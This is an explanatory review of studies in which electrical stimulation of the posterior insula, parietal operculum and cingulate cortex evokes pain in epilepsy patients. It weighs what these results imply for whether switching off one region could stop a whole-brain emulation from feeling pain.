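# Pain from electrical stimulation of the posterior insula and parietal operculum, and what it implies for silencing pain in a brain emulation

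## The region, the method and four questions about pain

The operculo-insular region is a small area of cortex deep in the side of each half of the brain, made up of the posterior insula and the inner part of a neighbouring fold, the parietal operculum. When clinicians pass a weak electric current through it in an awake patient, the patient sometimes feels pain. In the largest published survey of such stimulation, from Lyon in 2012, no other part of the cortex had that effect. Pain can survive extensive damage to the same tissue, however, so the stimulation finding does not by itself show that pain happens there. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) describes strokes in this region that left people with chronic pain, and patients with insular damage who still recognised a painful stimulus as painful.

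The puzzle matters for whole-brain emulation, which is software meant to simulate a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour and perhaps its experience. If one small region produced all pain, an engineer could switch off its simulated counterpart and run the emulation without fear of hurting it. Otherwise, the emulation might still feel pain after that change, while the team wrongly believed it couldn't.

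### Where the region lies

The cortex is the folded sheet of grey matter on the outside of the brain. On each side a deep groove, the sylvian fissure, separates the temporal lobe below from the frontal and parietal lobes above. The insula (Latin for "island") is a patch of cortex hidden at the bottom of this groove. The anatomist Johann Christian Reil first described it in 1809. It makes up less than two per cent of the cortical surface, according to *The Insula*, a review by Rachidi, Minotti and colleagues (2021) of what happens when clinicians stimulate it. A groove across the insula divides it into an anterior part, with three short ridges, and a posterior part, with two long ones.

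The folds of cortex that border the fissure are called opercula, or lids. The parietal operculum covers the back of the insula. Its outer face is part of the visible side of the brain. At the edge of the fissure, the cortex folds inward and continues to the top of the posterior insula, so the two areas form one continuous sheet. An electrode that goes straight in from the side passes through an operculum before it reaches the insula, which is one practical reason for giving the two areas a joint name.

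The first and second somatosensory areas, SI and SII, handle sensation from the body. SI occupies the postcentral gyrus, a ridge that runs down the side of the brain just behind the border between the frontal and parietal lobes, and is outside the operculo-insular region. SII lies in the parietal operculum, so its inner part belongs to the operculo-insular region.

Signals about harm reach the cortex mainly by the spinothalamic pathway, which also carries temperature. It has three links:

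- Nerve endings in the skin and other tissues respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to do damage. They send signals to the spinal cord along two kinds of thin fibre, the faster A-delta fibres and the slower C fibres.
- In the dorsal horn, the rear part of the cord's grey matter, these fibres contact a second set of neurons. The second neurons cross to the other side of the cord and climb to the thalamus, a cluster of relay nuclei in the middle of the brain. Because of the crossing, each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the body.
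- A third set of neurons runs from the thalamus to the cortex.

In the textbook account, that last link ends in SI. Bergeron and colleagues describe newer work in primates that complicates this. Anatomists traced the neurons of lamina I, the outermost layer of the dorsal horn, which supply roughly half of the ascending spinothalamic fibres in humans. These neurons project to their own target in the thalamus, which projects to the groove along the top of the insula, not to SI. On this account, pain and temperature signals arrive mainly in the posterior insula. Because the tracing was done in animals, the exact endpoint in humans is partly inferred by analogy.

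The spinothalamic pathway, which ends in the operculo-insular region, is one of at least two routes that carry signals of injury into the brain. *Convergence of sensory and limbic noxious input into the anterior insula* proposes a model in which a second system, the spino-parabrachial, runs in parallel with it. This system passes through the brainstem and reaches the amygdala, which plays a large part in fear and other emotions.

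### Nociception and pain

Everything described so far is nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) distinguishes nociception from pain, which is an experience, and warns against inferring pain from activity in sensory neurons alone.

Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of each case. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, nociception raises the patient's heart rate and blood pressure, but the patient feels no pain. A patient with a certain kind of nerve pain after a stroke hurts without nociception, because no harmful stimulus is acting on the body.

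The same page places the circuitry of nociception mainly in the spinal cord, which is narrower than IASP's usage. By IASP's definition, a nociceptive neuron can be central or peripheral, so a neuron in the cortex can be one. A cell in the posterior insula that fires when a laser burns the hand might be part of the experience of pain or might be another relay that encodes the burn.

IASP's current definition, published in 2020, describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage or resembles the kind that is. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts two years of argument over the wording, and a few of the disputed points bear directly on brain stimulation.

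Because the definition includes experiences that resemble those associated with tissue damage, a burn that a patient feels in the left hand while current flows in the right insula counts as pain, even though the hand is undamaged and no nociceptor in it need have fired. The experience must also be unpleasant. A note to the 1979 definition excluded pricking feelings that resemble pain but are not unpleasant, and the revised definition still requires unpleasantness. This requirement matters here because electrical stimulation produces many tingles and prickles.

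The hardest point is what counts as evidence that someone is in pain. The philosopher Peter Singer, with Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, objected to the task force that the 1979 definition confused being in pain with how anyone can tell that someone is in pain. That definition included experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, which seems to require that the person can speak. The 2020 version drops the phrase, and its notes add that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain. Patients in stimulation studies can talk, so clinicians have the best evidence available, the patient's own report, but that report can fail to match what the patient feels.

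### How clinicians stimulate the region

The insula was hard to reach for most of the twentieth century because it lies deep in the brain, under a dense web of blood vessels. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated it during open operations in the early 1950s, but Rachidi and colleagues recount that interest lapsed because removing insular tissue carried too much risk for too little benefit. Interest revived in the early 2000s with stereo-EEG, in which a surgeon inserts thin electrodes through the skull deep into the brain and leaves them there to record. In one French series, the electrodes were 0.8 mm thick, and each had 5 to 15 metal contacts along its length.

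The patients have epilepsy that drugs do not control, and their doctors are considering surgery to remove the tissue where seizures start. *Stimulation Mapping Using Stereoelectroencephalography* describes when doctors implant electrodes. Typically the MRI shows no obvious cause, or scalp EEG and other scans conflict. The team must already have a reasonable hypothesis about where the seizures begin, and the suspected tissue must be somewhere a surgeon can operate.

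Surgeons implant these electrodes to investigate seizures, not pain. They place them where a seizure might start, so some patches of cortex get dense coverage and others almost none. Clinicians then stimulate the cortex to reproduce the patient's seizures or the warning sensations that precede them (auras), and to find out what each area does before surgeons remove any of it.

The usual method is bipolar stimulation, in which current flows between two neighbouring contacts on the same electrode. Rachidi and colleagues give the spacing between contacts as 2 to 5 mm from centre to centre. They argue that this spacing keeps the stimulus fairly local, as does placing the contacts inside the cortex, where less current leaks away through the surrounding fluid. At 50 Hz, the stimulator delivers fifty brief pulses a second, with alternating polarity, usually for about five seconds. Currents range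 from 0.2 to 8 milliamps.

Papers use "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" inconsistently, so it is safer to give the frequency in hertz. Rachidi and colleagues call 50 Hz stimulation high-frequency, as most of the field does. Bergeron and colleagues call the stimulation that elicits pain low-frequency and contrast it with trains at 150 Hz.

Clinicians start with a low current and raise it in steps. *Topography of the insular cortex in heart rate control* describes starting at 0.5 milliamps and adding 0.5 at a time until the current has an effect or reaches 6 milliamps. The lowest current that produces a response is the threshold for that site. The patient sits in bed counting aloud, so that the team notices any speech disturbance at once, and reports any sensation right after each train. The team also watches the EEG for after-discharges, which are bursts of seizure-like activity that continue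 once the current stops. Most studies of insular function discard responses that come with an after-discharge or feel like the patient's aura, because they may reflect the epilepsy more than what the tissue normally does.

Stopping at threshold can spare the patient pain, but it can also miss sites where a stronger current would hurt. For example, a site where stimulation causes tingling at 2 milliamps and would have caused pain at 4 is recorded only as a tingling site.

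The other worry is suggestion. Patients know that they have electrodes in their brains and that a doctor is waiting for them to feel something, which could influence what they report. Clinicians control for this with sham trials, in which they run the whole routine with the current at zero. The most careful version is in a Stanford preprint, *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues, 2026). The stimulator mixed sham trials at random among the real ones. Staff set every trial silently and stayed out of the patient's direct line of sight so that their expressions couldn't give cues. The team accepted a report only if it came with real current and never with sham, came back when they stimulated the site again, and grew stronger as the current rose. Someone who knew neither the aims of the study nor the settings then transcribed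 the recordings word for word.

A report that passes those checks is very unlikely to be a product of expectation. The checks are less helpful in determining what the patient felt. The Stanford team put reports of pain and heat in one category, so the total for that category doesn't show how many reports were of pain.

Sham trials also cannot show where in the brain the experience arises, because current that excites neurons at one spot also sends signals down their fibres to every area they connect with. Parvizi and colleagues say that the effects of stimulation cannot be assumed to be purely local, and Rachidi and colleagues regard the matter as open. Stimulation can show that an experience can be started from a particular place, but this does not by itself show whether the experience depends on that place.

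### Four questions

Scientists usually present several kinds of evidence together when they argue that this region is linked to pain. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* opens with a typical list: the region's spinothalamic input, the effects of stimulation, seizures and lesions there, the responses that electrodes record, the activity that scanners detect, and the correlation between that activity and how much pain a person feels. Each kind of evidence is useful, but they bear on different questions, at least four of which need separate answers.

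- Does stimulation here elicit pain? An eliciting site is a place where stimulation produces a given experience in at least some trials. This is the easiest of the four to establish, because a clinician can turn on the current and ask.
- Is activity here sufficient for pain? Sufficient activity would produce the experience whatever the rest of the brain did. Stimulating an awake patient cannot show this by itself, since the rest of the patient's brain is present and working the whole time.
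- Is the region specific to pain? A pain-specific region is active for pain and for nothing else. To test this, someone has to try stimuli that do not hurt. A study that uses only painful ones can show that the region responds to pain but never that it responds to pain alone.
- Is the region necessary for pain? A necessary region is one without which the experience cannot occur. The "cannot" makes this a strong claim. One person who has entirely lost the region and still feels pain would refute it, while a hundred patients who feel less pain after partial damage would not prove it.

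A doorbell shows how the answers can differ. Pressing the button at the front door rings the bell, so the button is an eliciting site. Pressing it is not sufficient, because nothing happens if the battery is flat. The button is specific to the bell because it has no other use. If there is a second button at the back door, the front one is not necessary, and removing it would not stop callers at the back from ringing the bell. The battery is necessary, because neither button works without it, but it is not an eliciting site, because prodding it doesn't ring the bell. If it also powers the porch light, it is not specific to the bell either.

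## What stimulation of the region makes patients feel

Wilder Penfield spent more than twenty years stimulating the cortex of awake patients in Montreal and never identified an area for pain. He and Edwin Boldrey concluded that pain probably had little or no representation in the cortex. Decades later, clinicians in Lyon found that a weak current in the posterior insula and parietal operculum can cause pain. Penfield had rarely been able to reach this region.

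### Why Penfield found no pain area

Penfield stimulated the insula between 1945 and 1953, during operations for focal epilepsy, which starts in one part of the brain. *A Brief History of Insular Cortex Epilepsy* (Dubeau, 2022) describes the procedure. The patients had only a local anaesthetic, so they were awake and could report what they felt. When the surgeon removed part of the temporal lobe, this included the temporal operculum, which covers the insula from below. That exposed the lower insula, so Penfield could stimulate its surface directly.

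The frontal and parietal opercula hid the upper insula and most of the operculo-insular region from Penfield, who left them in place "for fear of producing severe neurological damage". He also had to finish his tests while the patient's skull was open, which left him little time. By contrast, Rachidi and colleagues describe stereo-EEG sessions of one to a few hours, spread over one or more days.

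Penfield and his co-author Faulk published their insular results in 1955. They had obtained responses from 82 points in 36 patients. Bergeron and colleagues break down most of these into two groups of similar size:

- Thirty-two stimulations affected the stomach and gut. Patients felt nausea or something rising in the abdomen, noticed a strange taste, or belched.
- Thirty stimulations affected the rest of the body. Patients felt tingling, numbness or warmth, usually in the mouth, throat or hand.

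The second group of sensations surprised Penfield, because seizures that seemed to involve the insula rarely produced them. They seemed to him much like the sensations he got by stimulating SI and SII.

These records do contain some pain. Dubeau reproduces the case notes for the stomach responses, which include a burning feeling in the upper abdomen in one patient and pain around the navel in another, who also felt sick and scared. Most teams today would discard both responses because the patients recognised the sensation as the start of one of their usual attacks. Both pains were also in the belly, so they gave Penfield no hint that the insula held a map of pain in the skin and limbs.

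His doubts about the method also apply to every later study. Many of his patients had old brain scars, which might have moved functions away from their normal places. Years of seizures might also have made the cortex easier to excite, so that current at one point activated a neighbouring area that would normally need a stronger stimulus.

### The Lyon series

The Lyon group published its first map of the insula, *Functional Mapping of the Insular Cortex*, in 2000. Ostrowsky, Isnard and colleagues reported that stimulation had an effect at 20 of 27 insular sites, in 10 of 14 patients. Stimulating the front of the insula produced sensations and movements of the internal organs, while stimulating the back produced sensations on the body, similar to those from the neighbouring opercula.

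Ostrowsky, Magnin and colleagues (2002), in *Representation of Pain and Somatic Sensation in the Human Insula*, studied 43 patients with drug-resistant temporal lobe epilepsy. Fourteen of them felt pain when the team stimulated the upper part of the posterior insula. Stimulating the posterior insula also produced non-painful bodily sensations in sixteen patients. The team concluded that the areas producing painful and non-painful sensations overlap.

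Most of the painful sites were in the right hemisphere. Ostrowsky and colleagues linked this to a hypothesis that the right hemisphere matters more for the survival of the species. A count from 14 patients is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and a majority on one side means little unless the team tested both sides equally. In the Stanford preprint, Parvizi and colleagues compared the two sides in 11 patients who had electrodes in both the left and right posterior insula. They found that 74% of sites responded on the left and 87% on the right, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). These figures cover every kind of sensation, so they do not test whether pain in particular is more common on the right.

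In 2006, Mazzola and colleagues, also at Lyon, compared the insula with SII. Pain accounted for 3 of 29 responses in SII and 19 of 207 in the insula, or about one in ten in each. Three painful responses are too few to estimate the SII rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times lower or more than double.

In their much larger 2012 survey, Mazzola and colleagues carried out 4,160 stimulations in 164 consecutive patients over twelve years, with electrodes in all the lobes of the cortex and currents between 0.2 and 4 milliamps. Sixty of the stimulations caused pain somewhere on the body.

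Reviews usually quote the overall figure, which is that 1.4% of the 4,160 stimulations caused pain. That percentage depends more on where the surgeons put the electrodes than on how readily the operculo-insular region produces pain. All the painful stimulations were in SII or the insula, but 3,602 of the total were elsewhere. Placing twice as many electrodes in the frontal lobe would have lowered the overall percentage without making the operculo-insular region any less likely to produce pain.

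Pain followed 11 of 86 stimulations in SII (12.8%) and 49 of 472 in the insula (10.4%), or 60 of 558 (10.8%) for the two areas combined. Bergeron and colleagues note that the painful sites were concentrated in the inner part of SII and the upper posterior part of the insula.

The 2012 Lyon figure of 10.8% is a share of stimulations, while the 2006 figures are shares of responses, so they measure slightly different things even though they look almost identical. The two measures differ because some stimulations produce no sensation. If a team stimulates 100 times and gets 80 responses, 10 of them painful, pain makes up 10% of stimulations but 12.5% of responses.

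A rate this low also helps to explain Penfield's result. If he had stimulated the region ten times, with a 10.8% chance of causing pain each time, he would still have had about a one in three chance of seeing no pain. With twenty stimulations, the chance would have been about one in ten. This calculation treats each stimulation as independent, but painful sites probably cluster in certain patients, so his chance of seeing no pain may have been higher.

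Mazzola and colleagues also measured how strong the stimulation had to be to cause pain. According to Bergeron and colleagues, the strength needed was lowest at the very back of the posterior insula and increased towards the front. One explanation is that the cells that set off pain are near the back, and current applied further forward has to spread to reach them. Another is that cells further forward can also set off pain but are harder to excite. In both cases, a limit of 4 milliamps would miss some sites where a stronger current would cause pain, especially towards the front.

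In Lyon, stimulating the insula produced non-painful sensations far more often than pain. Bergeron and colleagues count 151 responses of tingling, pulsation, vibration or numbness, 35% of all responses to stimulation of the insula. Some patients disliked these feelings and compared them to pins and needles or a slight electric current, but the Lyon group still classed them as non-painful. Its count of painful responses is therefore fairly conservative.

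### Pain from a different gyrus in Grenoble

A team in Grenoble found pain at about the same rate as the Lyon team, but in the anterior insula rather than the posterior. Afif and colleagues studied 25 patients with electrodes that ran obliquely through the frontal or parietal lobe into the insula. They report in *Middle short gyrus of the insula implicated in pain processing* that 8 of 83 responses (9.6%) were painful, in five patients. All eight came from the upper part of the middle short gyrus, one of the three ridges in the anterior insula.

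A misjudged electrode position is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Grenoble team located each contact by overlaying a CT scan taken after surgery on an MRI taken before it.

The pains were different, though. Four of the eight were in the head, and the other four were pinpricks on the arms, shoulders and trunk, either on both sides of the body or on the same side as the electrode. Bergeron and colleagues add that the painful responses included headache and throat pain. Because the spinothalamic pathway crosses over, pain from its cortical target should mostly be on the side of the body opposite the electrode. Pinpricks on the same side do not fit this pattern well.

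The Lyon group classed pins and needles as non-painful, while the Grenoble group counted repeated pinpricks as pain. The two terms may describe different feelings, and a pinprick can hurt. But if the four pinprick responses were counted as non-painful tingling, the Grenoble pain rate would fall from 9.6% to 4.8%, and all the remaining pain would have been felt in the head.

Headache could originate outside the cortex. Blood vessels and membranes at the surface of the brain are sensitive to pain, and stray current could have reached some of those over the insula. This is a guess, and the published descriptions are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

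Replication by other teams is the better test, and the Stanford group did not find pain in the same gyrus. Parvizi and colleagues stimulated 159 pairs of contacts in the anterior insula of 43 patients, a much larger sample than the one from Grenoble, and recorded visceral feelings and anxiety. Five patients are too many to dismiss, but the evidence is considerably stronger for the posterior insula than for the middle short gyrus.

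### Pain and heat at Stanford

In the Stanford preprint of March 2026, Parvizi and colleagues describe stimulating 342 pairs of neighbouring electrode contacts in the insulas of 50 patients. At 51% of the pairs, the patient reported a sensation that passed the team's checks against suggestion. The rate was 67% in the posterior insula and 32% in the anterior.

Stimulating 56 pairs, 16% of the total, produced pain or heat in 15 patients. Tingling, numbness and pressure were slightly more common, with 67 pairs producing them in 16 patients.

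The preprint describes four kinds of site within the same part of the insula. Some sites produced only pain, some only warmth, some both, and others tingling or pressure with neither. The total of 56 combines the first three kinds, so at most 56 pairs caused pain. No patient felt cold, whereas Grenoble patients had reported both cold and warmth, according to Bergeron and colleagues.

The median current that produced pain or heat was 3 milliamps, compared with 4 for all other responses and 4 at sites that produced no sensation. Stronger current therefore does not explain why patients felt pain.

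Most of the pain and heat responses came from the upper part of the posterior insula. Parvizi and colleagues used an atlas that divides the insula into 16 areas by how their cells look under a microscope. They calculated how often each area produced each kind of sensation, then used a clustering algorithm to group areas with similar results, which produced four regions. The region in the upper posterior insula accounted for 78.5% of the pain and heat responses, and the one below it accounted for the other 21.5%.

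Some of that concentration follows from the method. The algorithm grouped areas partly by how often stimulating them produced pain or heat, so one group was bound to contain many of these responses. The more persuasive finding is that the grouped areas form a compact patch of cortex, even though the algorithm used only the sensations. These areas also have a dense fourth layer, which is typical of cortex that receives sensory signals directly, and the patch is close to where anatomists expect the spinothalamic pathway to end.

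Moving the stimulation across the border of this patch could change what a patient felt. The team gives four examples, each from a single patient, in which the sensation switched from tingling or pressure to pain or heat between contacts 3 to 5 mm apart (centre to centre) on either side of the border. The current was therefore unlikely to be spreading through the whole area, since neighbouring contacts would then have produced much the same feeling. The pain could still arise away from the contact, because two nearby groups of cells can send their signals to different places.

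No patient reported anxiety when the team stimulated the posterior insula, even when the pain was clearly unpleasant. Only stimulation further forward caused anxiety, in five patients. The pain still meets the IASP definition, which does not require fear. The setting may also have helped keep patients calm, because they knew a doctor controlled the current, and each trial lasted at most four seconds. Equally strong pain might well frighten someone who didn't know what was causing it or when it would end.

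In the preprint, Parvizi and colleagues also address Penfield's worry about epileptic tissue. Only ten of the patients had seizures that started in the insula, and the researchers excluded the affected contacts. In most patients the insula looked normal on scans. They also cite their separate study, in which stimulating abnormal insular tissue caused the same kinds of sensation as stimulating normal tissue. This evidence makes it hard to argue that the pain is a product of the patients' epilepsy, although they still aren't equivalent to healthy volunteers.

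### Where on the body patients feel it

Patients feel these sensations in a hand, a leg or the face rather than at the electrode site, and usually on the side of the body opposite the electrode. At Stanford, patients specified a side in slightly more than half of the reports from the posterior insula. When they named the left or the right, it was the side opposite the electrode in 99.2% of cases.

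Neighbouring parts of the insula tend to correspond to neighbouring parts of the body. Penfield saw part of this pattern when stimulation behind the insula's central groove caused feelings in his patients' opposite hand and arm, while stimulation in front of it mainly affected the lips, tongue, mouth and throat, often on both sides. He rarely evoked feelings in the leg. Dubeau suggests this was because Penfield could not easily reach the upper rear part of the insula, and the later maps support this explanation by placing the leg at the back.

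In Lyon, Ostrowsky and colleagues saw a trend towards a body map for both painful and non-painful sensations. Rachidi and colleagues, who reviewed the later work on pain, describe a possible map with the face in front of the arm and leg.

The Stanford map is more detailed. In the upper posterior insula, 64% of the sites that produced pain, heat or another bodily sensation did so in only one part of the body. The arm accounted for 45% of these, the leg for 22%, the mouth for 19% and the rest of the head for 13%. Most of the arm responses involved the hand. The team found no clear map in the lower posterior insula, where about 22% of the responses covered three or more body parts, compared with 5% in the upper region.

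The team measured positions on a standard brain template to compare patients whose brains differ in shape. On average, the leg sites were 6 mm behind the arm sites, and the arm sites were about 3 mm behind the mouth sites. The standard deviation within each group was 3 to 4 mm. The average order is clear, but the arm and mouth areas overlap a good deal, so a clinician could not confidently predict from a contact's position whether a patient will feel the stimulation in the arm or the mouth.

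Parvizi and colleagues checked the order of body parts against recordings from 37 patients in Milan, whose doctors had given small electric shocks to nerves in the jaw, arm and leg while electrodes in the insula recorded the response. Responses to leg shocks were again at the back, with the arm in the middle and the jaw in front. All three were 4 to 8 mm further back than in the Stanford map, so the order matched better than the exact positions.

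This check supports a map of the body, but not specifically a map of pain. The Milan doctors set the shocks just above the level that makes a muscle twitch, and such shocks mostly excite the fibres for touch and movement. The Stanford map also combines painful and painless sensations, and all the mouth responses were painless. Bergeron and colleagues describe more direct evidence, from recordings in anaesthetised macaques, that signals of injury follow the same order. Cells at the top of the posterior insula responded to damaging heat and hard pinches, with cells for the foot at the back, the hand in the middle and the face in front.

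### Comparing the series

The table puts the main results side by side. The last column describes where the painful sites were.

| Series | What the team counted | Painful | Share | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penfield and Faulk, Montreal, 1955 | 82 responsive points in the insula, 36 patients | A few belly pains | – | Insula, mostly the lower part |
| Ostrowsky and colleagues, Lyon, 2002 | 43 patients | 14 patients | 33% of patients | Upper posterior insula |
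| Mazzola and colleagues, Lyon, 2006 | 29 responses in SII, 207 in the insula | 3 in SII, 19 in the insula | 10% and 9% of responses | SII and insula |
| Afif and colleagues, Grenoble | 83 responses in the insula, 25 patients | 8 responses, 5 patients | 9.6% of responses | Upper middle short gyrus (anterior insula) |
| Mazzola and colleagues, Lyon, 2012 | 86 stimulations in SII, 472 in the insula | 11 in SII, 49 in the insula | 12.8% and 10.4% of stimulations | Inner SII and upper posterior insula |
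| Parvizi and colleagues, Stanford, 2026 | 342 pairs of contacts in the insula, 50 patients | 56 pairs, 15 patients (pain or heat) | 16% of pairs | Posterior insula, mostly the upper part |

Stanford's percentage is the highest in the column, but it includes painless warmth. It also counts each pair of contacts once, however many times the team stimulated it. Stanford's rate for pain alone could therefore be higher or lower than Lyon's.

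The share of patients who feel pain is also hard to compare, because it depends on how many contacts each patient has in the right place. Fifteen of the 50 Stanford patients (30%) felt pain or heat, but only 37 of the 50 had any stimulation in the posterior insula, and the share among those 37 is 41%. A hospital that puts more electrodes in the posterior insula will find more patients who feel pain there, even if its patients' brains are no different.

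Adding the rows together would not give a better estimate either. Three of them come from Lyon, where the 2012 survey covered twelve years of consecutive patients, so some people probably appear more than once. The responses within a series also aren't independent. At Stanford, the 15 patients contributed almost four pairs each on average, so a few people with many painful sites could account for much of the total.

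Current strengths are hard to compare between hospitals too, because the effect of a pulse depends on its duration as well as its current. Multiplying the two gives the pulse's electric charge. At Stanford, each pulse lasted 0.2 milliseconds, so a 3-milliamp pulse carried 0.6 microcoulombs. A pulse five times as long at the same current would carry five times the charge and could excite cells further away. A threshold in milliamps is therefore most useful for comparing sites within one study, as Mazzola and colleagues did when they found that pain required less current towards the back.

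The table omits several other teams' surveys of the insula because the usual summaries of their work do not separate pain from other bodily sensations. Rachidi and colleagues tabulate seven general surveys and group all bodily sensations into one category. That category's share of the responses ranges from 22% in the first Lyon series to 69% in a series of 61 patients published by Pugnaghi and colleagues in 2011. The reviewers suggest that differences in electrode placement and stimulation settings may explain such variation. Because the frequency of bodily sensations as a whole can vary threefold between series, a difference of a few percentage points in the frequency of pain is weak evidence that the patients' brains differ.

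## Whether pain can be evoked anywhere else in the cortex

In their 2012 survey, Mazzola and colleagues in Lyon carried out 4,160 stimulations, 3,602 of them outside the insula and SII. None of those 3,602 caused somatic pain, which is pain in the skin, muscles or joints. However, the team tested some of the most likely alternatives only a few dozen times and left certain kinds of pain out of the total, so the result does not establish that the operculo-insular region is the only part of the cortex where stimulation hurts. A team at a hospital in Beijing has since reported pain from stimulating a different part of the cortex.

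### How much a run of zeros can rule out

If each stimulation of an area causes pain with probability p, the chance of seeing no pain in n stimulations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For all 3,602 stimulations together, the bound is 0.08%, or about one painful stimulation in 1,200.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the electrodes cover some parts of the cortex far more densely than others. In *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex*, Soulier, Mauguière and colleagues (2022) reviewed 13,078 stimulations performed at the same hospital from 2000 to 2019, and 48% of them were in the temporal lobe. Painless stimulations there, however many, don't show whether stimulating SI can cause pain.

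Some areas deserve separate attention because there was already some reason to think they are involved in pain. SI is one, as the textbook end of the spinothalamic pathway. Another is the cingulate cortex, a curved strip on the inner face of each hemisphere. According to *Supraspinal Mechanisms Underlying Ocular Pain*, scans taken during painful stimulation show activity in its middle part more consistently than in the rest. The supplementary motor area, which lies just above the cingulate and helps prepare movements, can also produce bodily sensations when clinicians stimulate it.

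Mazzola and colleagues stimulated these areas 335 times, which is 9% of their 3,602 stimulations. The table gives the upper bound for each area. The last column is adjusted because stimulations in the same patient are not independent.

| Area | Stimulations (none painful) | Upper bound if independent | Upper bound if worth a third as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 128 | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Anterior cingulate | 108 | 2.7% | 8.0% |
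| Supplementary motor area | 64 | 4.6% | 13.1% |
| Mid-cingulate | 35 | 8.2% | 22.6% |

The formula treats every stimulation as independent, as if each came from a different person. But a patient has several contacts in the same area, often a few millimetres apart on one electrode. If some people's cortex produces pain readily and other people's never does, then five painless stimulations in one patient are much weaker evidence than one in each of five patients.

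Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of stimulations per patient and ρ is the correlation between results in the same patient. The last column assumes five stimulations per patient and a correlation of 0.5, so the divisor is 3. Five is realistic, since a large Beijing series of cingulate stimulations averaged 4.9 sites per patient. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and a team that has evoked no pain cannot estimate the correlation from its own data.

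The rate of pain inside the operculo-insular region was 10.8%. The corrected upper bound for SI is below that, so stimulating SI very probably causes pain less often, although the true rate could still be a few per cent. For the mid-cingulate, the corrected bound is about twice the operculo-insular rate, so 35 painless stimulations are too few to show that the two regions differ.

*The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* also omits pain from the effects of stimulating SI, listing only tingling and changes of temperature. *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy* (Caprara, Ali and colleagues, 2023) is less consistent. It first states that Mazzola's team could elicit tingling, pain and thermal sensations from SI, SII and the insula alike, which contradicts the zero in 128 for SI. It later reports that clinicians could reproduce the pain of patients' seizures by stimulating the insula or SII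 but never SI. The first statement is probably a loose summary of the sensations that the three areas produce between them.

### Pains missing from the count

The survey found no somatic pain from stimulation outside the operculo-insular region. Mazzola and colleagues also recorded 14 headaches and 5 unpleasant abdominal sensations, which they excluded from their count of pain responses. Even if all 19 had come from outside that region, they would amount to 0.5% of the stimulations there.

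The headaches, like those in Grenoble, may have started in membranes or blood vessels outside the cortex. Abdominal pain is harder to dismiss, because it counts as pain under IASP's definition. In the larger Lyon series, Soulier and colleagues found abdominal pain after 31 stimulations. The association was statistically significant for two structures, the posterior insula (odds ratio 6.8) and the amygdala (5.9). The team calculated these ratios against cortex outside both the operculo-insular areas and the limbic system (a group of structures that includes the amygdala, hippocampus and cingulate). An odds ratio is finite only if the comparison group also had cases, so presumably at least one of the pains came from this other cortex.

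The amygdala is a cluster of nuclei beneath the temporal cortex, so pain evoked there is an exception to "the only place in the brain" but not to "the only place in the cortex". Epilepsy might also explain some of these pains. A rising feeling in the stomach is the most common warning of seizures that begin in the inner temporal lobe, and up to 67% of patients with such seizures have it. Soulier and colleagues excluded stimulations that caused an after-discharge, but a brief pulse might still have triggered the start of a patient's usual aura. The confidence intervals are also very wide, at 1.8 to 19.0 for the amygdala and 1.4 to 32.8 for the posterior insula.

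Older records also contain a few ambiguous cases. In rare instances, Penfield's patients called a tingling "unpleasant". Unpleasantness is necessary for pain but not sufficient, since nausea is unpleasant too, and it is too late to ask those patients whether the tingling hurt. Scattered reports also describe pain or discomfort behind the breastbone after stimulation of the frontal lobe.

Stopping at threshold could hide further cases of pain, particularly in SI, where stimulation readily causes tingling. A survey that mostly used threshold currents can show that tingling comes first in SI, but it is much weaker evidence that higher currents would never cause pain there. In the Stanford insula study, pain and heat needed less current than other sensations, but nobody knows whether the same would hold in SI.

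### Pain from the cingulate cortex

Until recently, clinicians had little chance to test whether stimulating the cingulate causes pain. *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Brain Function* explains that surface electrodes reach the cingulate poorly because the surgeon has to slide them down between the two hemispheres. Stereo-EEG electrodes can go straight in from the side.

In *Pain-Related Neurons in the Human Cingulate Cortex* (1999), Hutchison and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in the anterior cingulate and found some that responded selectively to painful heat and painful pressure. Electrical stimulation there did not hurt, so the area does not appear to be a site where stimulation can evoke pain. These neurons might still contribute to pain when the rest of the brain is also responding to an injury.

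The main evidence that pain can be evoked outside the posterior insula and parietal operculum is more recent. In *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed stimulations at 1,141 cingulate sites in 234 patients at a Beijing hospital. Stimulation caused pain at 30 sites (2.6%). Patients felt it in the head, eye socket, throat, knee and calf, and described it as pricking, swelling, constricting, stabbing or like an electric shock. Some also had nausea or palpitations.

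Pain in the knee or calf is clearly somatic and is unlikely to come from a membrane over the brain. Headaches are less clearly somatic and could come from that membrane. Deng and colleagues do not give separate totals for the head and the limbs, so the number comparable with Lyon's zero could be anywhere from a few to most of the 30.

Their methods are reasonable but less strict than Stanford's. They excluded patients whose seizures began in the cingulate or who had visible damage at the electrode sites, and they classified auras, seizures and after-discharges separately. Patients did not know when or where the current was flowing. However, they describe no sham trials and no requirement that a sensation recur when the stimulation was repeated. They also counted "electric shock-like" feelings as non-painful bodily sensations, so whether a jolt was classified as pain depended on how the patient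 described it and how a clinician recorded it.

The pains were unevenly spread along the cingulate:

| Part of the cingulate (atlas label) | Sites | Painful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caudodorsal area 24 (A24cd) | 125 | 7 | 5.6% |
| Caudal area 23 (A23c) | 167 | 9 | 5.4% |
| Ventral area 23 (A23v) | 119 | 4 | 3.4% |
| Dorsal area 23 (A23d) | 226 | 6 | 2.7% |
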